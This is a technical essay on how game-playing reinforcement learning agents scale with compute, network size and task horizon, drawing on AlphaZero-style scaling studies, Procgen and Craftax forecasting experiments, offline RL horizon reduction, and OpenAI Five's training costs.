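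Their networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons. They trained each size six times from different random starting points and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, each searching 300 positions per move. They also compared the Connect Four agents with a perfect solver. The Pentago benchmark was one of their best agents, given ten times as much search and a four-terabyte database that made its first 17 moves perfect.

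A power law can describe the results. In the Elo system, a player's strength can be written as a number γ, where Elo = 400 × log₁₀(γ), and the player's chance of beating an opponent is their γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, C, then γ is proportional to C^α, where α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

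Connect Four and Pentago both had an exponent of 0.55. The table also includes Hex and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds that Neumann and Gros cover in an appendix. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, using Jones's slope of 510 for Hex.

| Game | Legal moves per turn | Moves per game | Compute exponent | Elo gained from 10× compute | Compute needed to gain 400 Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
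| Hex, 9×9 and smaller | up to 81 | up to 81 | 1.3 | 510 | 6× |
| Connect Four | up to 7 | 25 on average | 0.55 | 220 | 66× |
| Pentago | up to 288 | 17 on average | 0.55 | 220 | 66× |
| Oware | up to 6 | 100 on average | 0.37 | 150 | 500× |

The matching exponents for Connect Four and Pentago suggest that the number of legal moves has little effect on how fast agents improve with compute. The two games may still need different amounts of compute, because the exponent describes only the slope of the line, not where it starts.

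The difference from Hex is a bigger problem for forecasting. A developer whose agent is 400 Elo short of the target would budget for six times the compute if they assumed the game behaves like Hex, but would need 66 times if it behaves like Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why the results differ. The cause may be the games themselves, or it may be that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs all had the same depth. They also used mostly default training settings and warn that better ones could change the exponents. I would therefore treat 0.55 as a measurement of one training set-up on these games, and measure it again for any new game.

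The results also cast doubt on a simple explanation of the Hex data. Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, as it would if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. But the two-thirds rule requires an exponent of exactly 1. The fitted slope for Hex implies a win rate of 71%, and an exponent of 0.55 implies 59%.

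### How large the network should be

Neumann and Gros also measured how playing strength depends on network size when training compute is plentiful. Strength grew as a power of network size, with an exponent of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Combining this law with the one for compute gives the best network size for a given budget. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 4.2 times larger, which leaves enough compute for about 2.4 times as much practice. The sizes of the best agents at each budget fit this prediction well.

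The best use of a compute budget was to train a larger network and stop while it was still improving. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were instead trained for long final stretches that brought little improvement. Neumann and Gros extrapolated their trend in optimal network size to the compute budgets of these two systems and found that both networks were too small by a factor of up to 100.

If that is right, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have been stronger for the same money, and reaching their level of play requires less money than their training cost. But the trend comes from small, simple networks on small boards, while these two systems used a different type of network on Go, chess and shogi. Neumann and Gros say the trend might not carry over. With the lower exponents they measured in Oware, the two systems' networks still come out too small, but by much less.

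A smaller network can also be the better choice because it takes less time to run, which lets the agent search more positions in the time available. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, strength rose with network size until the networks were so large that the agents could do very little search.

### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, the largest networks played worse than smaller ones even with the same amount of search. Neumann and Gros first suspected the input format, because their Oware networks received seed counts instead of the zeros and ones used for the other two games. They later proposed a different explanation, based on how often different positions come up during training.

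*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that positions in agents' practice games of Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers roughly follow Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in ordinary text. Under this law, if positions are ranked from most to least common, their frequency falls in proportion to 1/rank. In the practice games, it fell in proportion to 1/rank^α, with α between 0.75 and 1.05. Random play produces a similar pattern. If a game offers seven moves at every turn and the players choose at random, the starting position comes up in every game, each of the seven positions after the first move in one game out of seven, and each of the 49 after the second move in one game out of 49.

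One theory uses Zipf's law to explain why language models improve so predictably with size. It assumes that a network learns the most common items first and that the number of items it can learn is proportional to its size. A larger network also learns rarer items, but each new item helps less because it comes up less often, so the improvement follows a power law.

AlphaZero agents partly fit this theory. In Connect Four, their errors in judging positions increase steadily from the most common positions to the rarest, and larger networks make smaller errors. The rare positions mostly occur late in the game, when little is left to calculate and a solver needs far less time. The agents are therefore better at the harder positions, which they have seen more often.

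Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly their trained Connect Four agents chose moves during matches. This changed both how steeply the frequencies fell and how fast strength increased with network size. The chance of choosing an optimal move stayed the same over the range they used, so they conclude that the frequencies themselves affect the scaling law. That seems reasonable, but there is still no formula for forecasting Elo from the frequencies in a new game.

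Oware and checkers have an unusual pattern of frequencies because players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a checkers board. In Oware, the most common positions are all openings, but from about rank 160 onwards, more than 80% are from late in the game.

The larger Oware networks judged these late positions better than the smaller networks did, but the early positions worse. The largest network improved on the early positions at first, then got worse as training continued. Errors in early positions matter more than gains in late ones, because the opening matters a lot and even a search without the network can usually find the right move near the end. In both Oware and checkers, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with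 different training settings reached higher ratings, so the fall wasn't due to agents reaching perfect play.

It is less clear why the networks forget the openings. Neumann and Gros suggest that the result of a late position hardly changes as the agent improves, while the expected result of an opening changes a lot, so the network has to keep relearning the openings and may lose some of its ability to learn. They call this explanation hypothetical and add that removing all the late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem.

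A developer who had tested only small networks on Oware or checkers would have seen a steady trend, trained a much larger network and ended up with a weaker agent. Counting the positions in a small agent's practice games might give some warning, at least in a game like Oware, where the change is abrupt. In checkers the change is gradual and takes far more data to see. Neumann and Gros point out that chess and Go games usually end with many more pieces on the board, so the same problem may not arise there, but they didn't train agents on either game.

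## Experiments on task length and on predicting large runs from small ones

The Hex experiments couldn't separate the compute needed for longer games from the compute needed for more legal moves. Separating them requires a task that gets longer while everything else stays the same. Many games also have no opponent and therefore no Elo rating, so a developer can extrapolate only the game's own score.

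### Scores that rise unevenly

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter from the Procgen collection, to illustrate why scores are hard to extrapolate. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent with that skill needs little more to average 15 or 20. The score therefore rises unevenly during training, and a trend fitted to one stretch can predict the next badly.

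They solve this by measuring an agent's intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same average score. Suppose an agent averages 12 points after 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training, but a smaller network of the same design can reach 12 points with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the least for any size. Both agents then have an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but only the smaller one is on the compute frontier.

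Finding this minimum directly would mean training networks of many sizes, several times each because learning curves are noisy. Hilton and colleagues instead jointly fitted a formula that gives intrinsic performance from network size and practice, and a rising curve that converts scores into compute. They trained agents on three Procgen games, each in an easy and a hard version, for 200 million steps, with networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size. They also used a simple digit-labelling task and a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a video game normally played by two teams of five.

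The same kind of formula fitted all of these once they left out the early part of training. For the hard version of StarPilot it is

I^(−0.245) = (0.00455 / P)^0.453 + (13.1 / E)^0.533

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), E is the number of environment steps, and I is the intrinsic performance in units of P × E. One unit is about 2,100 FLOP. The first term on the right is the shortfall from the network's limited size, and the second is the shortfall from limited practice. The table applies the formula to three runs.

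| Parameters | Steps | Compute used (P × E) | Intrinsic performance | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 million | 50 million | 6.2 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 67% |
| 1.2 million | 200 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 98% |
| 9.9 million | 200 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 55% |

The second run is about as efficient as possible. The third produces a stronger agent, but 200 million steps is too few for such a large network. A smaller network trained for more steps could have matched that agent with little more than half the compute.

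In the main Procgen experiments, the best network size grew as compute to a power between 0.40 and 0.65, and in Dota 2 the power was about 0.76. Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact exponents because they didn't use a separate training schedule for each compute budget, and some of their networks hadn't trained long enough to reach the frontier. They think careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, as it does for language models, but consider their results inconclusive.

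The formula can also include the compute used to run the game. If simulating one step takes as much compute as running a network of 100,000 parameters, shrinking the agent's network from 10,000 parameters to 1,000 reduces the total compute per step by only about 8%, and the agent learns less from each step. Training a network that uses much less compute than the game is usually wasteful.

A more basic limitation is that developers can't use intrinsic performance to predict what score a larger run will reach, because the curve that converts scores into compute ends at the best score in the data. They can use it only to help decide how to divide a budget between network size and practice. Forecasting a result requires a measure that changes smoothly with compute without being converted. Hilton and colleagues found one for CoinRun, a game in which the agent either collects a coin at the end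 of the level or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, and halving the ratio took four to six times as much compute.

### What a longer horizon adds

In the experiment on task length, the agent labels handwritten digits. At each step it sees a randomly drawn digit, names it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answers do not affect which digits come next.

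Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon by changing how the agent assigns credit. The agent credits each label with all the rewards that follow, but multiplies each reward by the discount rate γ once for every step of delay. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for horizons h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. At h = 256, γ is 0.992, and a reward 100 steps later counts for almost half its value.

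Since the digits are independent, the later rewards say nothing about whether the current label was right. The agent can learn their average and subtract it, but the fluctuations around that average remain as noise in the credit. If a single reward has variance V, the variance of this noise is

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × V = ¼ × (h + 1/h − 2) × V

For example, if the agent gets 90% of the digits right, V is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At a horizon of 256 the noise has a variance of about 5.7, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the correct label is worth only 1 point.

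An agent can average out this noise by taking more steps before each update. If the variance doubles, it needs twice as many steps. Part of the variance comes from the task itself and is present even at h = 1, while the rest grows almost in proportion to h. The training needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore equal a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon h.

The last column of the next table gives invented figures for the practice needed. We assume that the task takes 1 million steps at h = 1 and that the noise at h = 16 adds half a million steps.

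| Horizon h | Discount rate γ | Variance of credit noise | Steps needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.02 million |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 1.5 million |
| 64 | 0.97 | 1.4 | 3.2 million |
| 256 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 10 million |
| 512 | 0.996 | 11.5 | 19 million |

Doubling the horizon from 1 to 2 hardly changes the number of training steps needed here, while doubling it from 256 to 512 nearly doubles that number. A developer who assumed that steps grow in proportion to the horizon from h = 1 would expect to need 256 million steps at h = 256 instead of 10 million.

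The real agents behaved much like this. Hilton and colleagues counted the steps each network size needed to label 99% of the digits correctly, and the counts closely fit a constant plus a term linear in the horizon length. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell slightly as the horizon grew, and the researchers attributed this to their training settings.

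The main weakness of this experiment as a guide to games is that its steps are independent. The silent combination lock is hard because the agent has to find the right sequence before it gets any reward. The digit agent doesn't have to search this way, because its actions don't affect what happens next and it is rewarded immediately for each correct label. As Hilton and colleagues point out, the linear result therefore accounts for the extra training needed because of noisy credit assignment, but not for the training needed for exploration. They also leave open whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the constant term negligible.

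### From digits to Dota 2

Hilton and colleagues estimate that, for a given network size, efficient training takes around 2,000 times longer on one-against-one Dota 2 than on the digit task with a horizon of 1. In generative modelling, images need only about 20 times as much training as text. The researchers suggest that Dota 2 has a longer horizon in some general sense, because its rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them.

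The factor of 2,000 seems to be a ratio of FLOP, because the published equations give about that ratio for a network of 100,000 parameters. But the digit runs used three times as many FLOP per parameter at each step, so the ratio in steps is about 6,000, or roughly 11 million digits compared with 70 billion steps of Dota 2.

The horizon may not explain most of this gap. By the same equations, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 on the digit task increased the efficient amount of compute only about fivefold for a network of just under a million parameters. That figure is rough because the larger networks hadn't finished learning at the long horizons, but it suggests that a factor of 2,000 would need either a very long horizon or other sources of difficulty, such as exploration and an opponent that is also learning. The two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each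 of these contributes.

The Dota 2 runs lasted between 14 and 83 billion steps. Hilton and colleagues measured playing strength with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Over most of the range, each extra point of TrueSkill took about 55% more compute, but the strongest agents departed from this trend. The researchers suspected that this family of networks has a maximum rating, and tried two formulas with a maximum, which came out at 35 points in one and 54 in the other. The researchers had no good reason to prefer either formula, so a forecast for a much larger run would depend heavily on which one a developer chose.

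### When more data does not help

Some of the most widely used training methods produce systematic errors that grow with the horizon and, unlike noise, do not average out with enough training.

These are value-based methods, which learn a value for each action and choose the action with the highest one. Many of them use temporal-difference learning, which trains the network towards the reward from the next step plus the network's own estimate of what will follow, instead of waiting for the end of the game to find out how good an action was. Any error in the estimate for one position passes into the target for the position before it, and so on back to the start.

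Suppose each link in this chain adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. Over 512 steps, the errors total about 51. If the agent sums 64 real rewards before using its own estimate, the chain has only eight links and the total error is 0.8.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested how much this matters in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't collect more. Their simulated robotics tasks included placing eight cubes, solving 20- and 24-button versions of the puzzle Lights Out with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they recorded up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

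None of the four standard methods tested could solve all four tasks, and adding more data often stopped helping well short of full success. The same methods generally did improve with more data on two easier tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the way the data was collected probably wasn't what caused the problem. Neither enlarging the network to 591 million parameters nor training five times as long fixed it.

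Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon with their own method, SHARSA, which adds up 25 or 50 real rewards before relying on an estimate. It also uses one policy to choose a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another to choose the actions to get there. The table compares the average success rates of SHARSA and SAC+BC, a standard method, a fifth of the way through training.

| Task | Method | 1 million steps of data | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
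| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights Out, 20 buttons | SAC+BC | 15% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| | SHARSA | 0% | 77% | 91% | 93% |
| Lights Out, 24 buttons | SAC+BC | 5% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| | SHARSA | 0% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Humanoid maze | SAC+BC | 2% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| | SHARSA | 43% | 51% | 43% | 48% |
| Eight cubes | SAC+BC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | SHARSA | 0% | 18% | 19% | 20% |

On the 20-button puzzle, a thousandfold increase in data took SAC+BC from 15% to 19%, while SHARSA with a hundredth of the largest dataset reached 77%. With only a million steps of data, though, SAC+BC did better than SHARSA on both puzzles. SHARSA also levelled off at around 20% on the eight cubes, and no method mastered all four tasks by the end of training.

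In the maze, summing real rewards over more steps was enough on its own to raise SAC+BC's success rate with the largest dataset from 5% to 82% at the same point in training. In the eight-cube task, this made no difference, and only methods that also chose subgoals had any success.

To test whether compounding errors were the cause, Park and colleagues used a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. They gave the agents data that covered every position and action evenly, which removed the need for exploration. One agent used its own value estimate after every step, and the other only after every 64 steps. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the first agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

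Shortening the horizon by adding up more real rewards brings back some of the noise that Hilton and colleagues measured. It also assumes that the recorded play was nearly optimal between one estimate and the next, because the agent credits an action with whatever happened afterwards, including mistakes. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning only from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies look identical, even with unlimited data. For instance, an agent that judges chess moves by the material won over the next ten moves can't recognise a sacrifice whose benefit comes after twenty.

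These results don't carry over directly to self-play, where the agent keeps collecting new games and can test its mistaken estimates. AlphaZero also trains its value estimates on the final results of games, which avoids building one estimate on another. A forecast therefore can't derive the amount of practice needed from a game's length alone, because it also depends on the learning method. Doubling the horizon might double the practice one method needs, while another might never learn the longer task.

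### Spending compute to save practice

Value-based methods can often learn more from the same practice by doing more computation. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, tested this on simulated robotics tasks by using larger networks and by updating the network more often for each step of practice, which raises r in the formula for training compute. They found that the practice needed to reach a given score is roughly a fixed minimum plus two terms, one that falls as the network grows and one that falls as updates become more frequent.

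Suppose, for example, that the minimum and the two other terms are a million steps each, and that the update term falls with the square root of the number of updates. Quadrupling the updates per step halves that term, so the agent needs 2.5 million steps instead of 3 million, but training compute rises by a factor of 3.3. This trade is worthwhile only if the game program is slow.

Fu and colleagues' formula was off by an average of 10.0% for the settings used to fit it, 14.9% for settings in between and 18.0% for settings outside that range. These errors are small compared with most others in this field. But the formula requires experiments on the task in question, and its constants differed between tasks, so it can't be used to make a first estimate for a new game. At the same total compute, putting all the extra into more updates required 26% more practice on average than the best mix of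 more updates and larger networks, and putting it all into larger networks required 11% more.

Fu and colleagues also found that settings tuned on a small network may not suit a large one. Large batches (many recorded steps per update) made small networks worse at judging situations they hadn't trained on, but helped large networks. To find out why, they trained a second network purely to copy the targets that the first one produced. If the first network was small, the second did badly on new data even when it was large. So the problem was mainly in the targets, which fits Park and colleagues' account of how errors spread. In one setting, the best batch size differed by a factor of about 40 between network sizes, although most choices near the best one needed less than 20% more practice.

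### Predicting a run a hundred times larger

The most direct test of forecasting is to predict a large run from small ones and then do the large run. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* for StarPilot and for Craftax, a game in which the player explores and fights through a series of levels. They used a simple actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value function together.

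Because scores in these single-player games are uneven, the researchers compared agents through artificial matches. Every agent plays the same 1,024 levels. On each level, the agent with the higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. Elo ratings are calculated from the win rates between all pairs of agents, with random play set to zero.

Zheng and colleagues first searched for good training settings by trying seven batch sizes and seven learning rates on four network sizes, at each of seven budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. They fitted trends to the best settings and used the trends to choose settings for larger runs. They then trained networks of many sizes at each budget from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, with ten repeats, to find the best size and the rating it reached. These ratings rose by about 241 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. Both figures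 are close to the 220 in Connect Four and Pentago, though ratings from invented matches may not be comparable with those from real ones.

The table compares the forecasts with the actual results. The last column converts the difference in Elo to an error in win rate. An error of 11 points means an agent with the forecast rating would beat the real agent 61% of the time instead of 50%.

| Game | Training compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Difference | Win-rate error |
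| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 | +5.8 points |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,087 | −44 | −6.4 points |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 | +11.4 points |

These are good forecasts for runs that used 10 and 100 times as much compute as any in the fit. Forecasts based on the average score did much worse in both games. The network size forecast for 10¹⁸ FLOP was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but these errors lowered the win rate by only 1 to 4 points compared with the best size tried.

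However, both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high, and a small error in Elo can mean a large error in compute. At the fitted slopes, making up 80 Elo would take a little over twice the compute, but the actual slopes were lower by then. In Craftax, the agent with the forecast network size gained only about 123 Elo between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, instead of 224. If that slower rate continued, reaching the forecast rating would take about 4.5 times the compute. Because there was only one network size at 10¹⁹ FLOP, we can't tell whether the trend was slowing or the size was a poor choice.

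The Craftax agent reached 54.0% of the maximum score, while the previous best published result was 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames (one frame is one environment step), about 34 times the earlier agent's 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues were trying to use compute well, not to use fewer frames, and the higher score doesn't show that their agent learned more from each frame.

The experiments needed for the forecast also used more compute than the run they forecast. The search for training settings at 10¹⁷ FLOP covered 196 combinations, and with five repeats of each it used about 10²⁰ FLOP per game, ten times the compute of a single run at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A method like this saves compute only if the final run is much larger than the ones in the study, or if a developer can use far fewer trials.

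The Elo ratings also need a human reference point before they can be used to forecast the resources required for expert play. In Craftax, human experts would have to play the same levels to provide one.

### An interval where the smaller network won

In Craftax, the best network size didn't always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared two network sizes at several small budgets. The larger one did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again by 10¹⁵. For this reason, they left the 10¹⁴ runs out of the fit for Craftax's training settings.

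Their explanation is based on the game's rules. On most levels, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door is already open, but it is surrounded by stone in the middle of a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight first, because fighting is easier. Later they discover that getting through the door earns more, and they stop fighting on the way.

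At that point the agent is replacing one skill with another, so it doesn't need a larger network to hold both. A smaller network gets more practice for the same compute, and for a while the extra practice matters more than network size. Zheng and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture, but records of what the agents achieved support it. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, agents of both sizes improved mainly at fighting and rarely got through the door. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they got through it while avoiding fights. Researchers use the term "ray interference" for this kind of conflict, in which one source of reward drowns out the learning signal from another.

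A trend fitted to the two budgets on either side of this switch would have predicted ever smaller networks, and more repeats would only have made that prediction look more certain. The switch is not visible in the steady trend from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that trend does not rule out another switch at a larger budget, for example when an agent first reaches a part of the game that rewards different skills.

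This is why Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every game. They think the pattern comes from how a game's rewards interact with the learning method, so changing either could change it. They tested only one method on two games, neither with an opponent, and suggest that value-based agents or agents that plan ahead may scale differently.

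## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings: the cost of teams, long games and large action spaces

The experiments discussed so far used small games, short tasks or a single player on each side. Much of the evidence on full-length team games comes from a few large projects that OpenAI, DeepMind and Tencent ran between 2017 and 2020. Hardware and training methods have changed since then, so the projects' absolute compute and engineering requirements are out of date. The developers also changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each feature of a game added to those requirements.

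### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in April 2019.

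A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which gives about 20,000 steps per game, compared with 150 to 211 moves in a game of Go, depending on the estimate. At each step, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values, such as the positions and health of units. OpenAI trained it on these values instead of screen images because rendering every frame would have multiplied the compute the project needed.

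The policy is a neural network with 159 million parameters. Most of them are in an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next, so the agent can account for enemies it saw earlier. The agent learned through self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI used reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties for events such as collecting gold or losing a hero. OpenAI also wrote rules by hand to choose which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and to control the courier that delivers items.

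### A million actions from 300 outputs

At each step, the agent chooses a kind of action (such as moving or attacking), a target unit, a spot on the map and a short delay. With up to 30 kinds of action, 189 units, 81 spots and 4 delays, there are 30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080 combinations, but many are invalid at any given moment. In the games against the champions, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 valid actions on average, depending on the hero.

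The network chooses each part of the action separately, so it needs about 30 + 189 + 81 + 4 = 304 outputs instead of 1.8 million. Hand-written filters also remove unavailable kinds of action, such as casting a spell that is still recharging, which left an average of 8.1 kinds to choose from in the games against the champions.

A large action space therefore added little to the compute per step. Teaching the agent to use rare actions was a bigger problem. When Berner and colleagues gave the agent a new action, it sometimes learned never to take that action, and so never found the few situations where doing so helped. Teleporting across the map needed its own targeting output, because a shared output would have learned almost entirely from the much more common spells used in fights.

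### What the training runs cost

OpenAI trained the main version of OpenAI Five from June 2018 to April 2019, with 180 days of actual training. It then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final game rules and network design. The table gives the compute used to update the network. The first row is an estimate based on OpenAI's statement that the final version had eight times the training compute of the version that played in August 2018.

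| Agent | Time taken | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main run, August 2018 | 1.5 months | about 100 | Lost both games to top players |
| Main run, April 2019 | 10 months | 770 | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| Rerun, July 2019 | 2 months | 150 | Won over 98% of games against the final main version |

Rerun became stronger than the April version with only about 1.5 times the compute of the August version, although OpenAI attributed the improvement between August and April to the eightfold increase in compute. Better training settings, a larger network and a finished version of the game must account for much of the difference. A developer who fitted a trend to the main run's 100 and 770 petaFLOP/s-days would have overestimated the compute needed for a clean run by a factor of five.

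These figures leave out the compute used to choose actions during practice games. By the formula in the opening section, playing without search takes a third as much compute as learning, so Rerun's total was probably around 200 petaFLOP/s-days. About 30% of the money spent on training went to the machines that updated the network, 30% to GPUs that chose actions, 30% to CPUs that ran the game, and 10% to everything else.

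We can also test the formula on Rerun. It went through about 56,000 versions, with 32 updates per version and 983,040 steps per update, or 1.8 × 10¹² steps in all. Each step includes a decision for each of the five heroes. At three forward passes per decision and two FLOP per parameter, the total is 97 petaFLOP/s-days, compared with the reported 150. The estimate is probably low because the network reuses some parameters for each of 189 units. This 1.5× error is small compared with the uncertainty about how many games a new project will need.

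Those steps amount to about 7,400 years of play, counting one team's view of each game. OpenAI gives 45,000 years for the main run.

Some of the compute went toward finishing training sooner. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, a batch eight times larger reached a given strength only about 2.5 times faster. If that ratio held throughout, Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch, but used only 47 petaFLOP/s-days. They suspect that the larger batch helps more later in training, so the actual compute saving would probably be smaller.

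### Changing the network without restarting

During the ten months of the main run, the game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI gave the agent more information, more actions and a larger network. Retraining from scratch after every change would have been too expensive, so the team used a set of methods it called "surgery" to change the trained network while keeping its skill.

Suppose the team wants to tell the agent when certain neutral creatures will next appear. The network needs a new input with a connection to each unit in the next layer. If the weights on these connections start at zero, the agent initially plays exactly as before. Training then moves the weights away from zero if the information is useful.

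Doubling the size of the LSTM was harder. If the new connections had started at zero, the new units would all have stayed identical. Large random values would have disrupted what the network had already learned. OpenAI used random values small enough not to cause a noticeable drop in strength. The change increased the network's parameter count from 44 million to 157 million.

Adding a new action could also disrupt the agent's play, even when the network was unchanged. One example is buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI switched control of buyback from a script to the network all at once, the agent used it badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which teammates and opponents misused buyback, and became much weaker. OpenAI therefore introduced new actions in a small share of practice games and slowly raised the share to 100%.

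OpenAI performed surgery more than 20 times. At Rerun's two months per run, 20 fresh starts would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days, though Berner and colleagues say they would have made fewer changes in that case. The team couldn't easily use surgery to remove parts of the network. The main run also levelled off below the strength Rerun reached, but the team had made many experimental changes to its training settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to surgery.

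The right compute figure for a forecast depends on how much of the work is already done. A developer with a finished simulator and tested settings could use Rerun's 150 petaFLOP/s-days. OpenAI needed the main run to get to that point, and that run had used 820 petaFLOP/s-days by the time OpenAI ended it. The two runs total 970, or 6.5 times the compute of Rerun, the final run. That ratio is above the 1.2 to 4 times estimated for the largest AI models, even though it excludes OpenAI's smaller experiments.

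### The cost of a 20,000-step game

OpenAI defined the agent's horizon as the length of a step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its value. The team lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 seconds during the main run. This raised the weight of a reward ten minutes away from less than 1/20,000 of its value, which the agent would effectively ignore, to about half.

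It makes sense to start training with a short horizon because a longer one adds noise to the credit for each action, as Hilton and colleagues measured on their digit task. A beginner can learn a lot from the next few seconds, while a skilled player gains more from planning ahead. To test this, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with several other horizons. Longer horizons increased its win rate up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, but with diminishing returns. Rerun used a horizon of only 360 seconds and still overtook the main version.

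They also removed all the extra rewards, so the agent learned only from winning or losing. With a one-hour horizon, it still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more practice than with reward shaping. So a 20,000-step game is not necessarily like the silent combination lock, where the agent learns nothing until it gets every step right. In self-play, a weak agent faces an equally weak opponent, so even a slight improvement can win it more games.

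Long games also made training data out of date. At first, OpenAI's machines played each game to the end before sending it for training. By then the data could be several hours old, and the policy had changed so much that the updates were often useless or harmful. The team switched to sending about 30 seconds of play at a time. In a later test, adding a delay of a few minutes slowed training significantly. The delay from waiting for full games depends on how long a game takes to simulate, so a faster simulator would reduce it even if the number of steps stayed the same.

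### What the match results show

The version that beat the champions could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed items that let a player control several units at once. Earlier matches had other restrictions, which are listed in the table.

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
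| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Several couriers, audience chose its heroes in game three |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | One courier, line-ups chosen in advance |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | 10–0 | One courier, line-ups varied |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 | One courier, teams took turns choosing from 17 heroes |

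The couriers made a large difference. According to OpenAI, giving each hero its own invulnerable courier provided a constant supply of healing items, so the agent's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI also notes in *The International 2018* (2018) that the opponents at the August tournament were much stronger than those the agent had faced 17 days earlier, so we can't tell from the losses how much the rule change alone hurt the agent.

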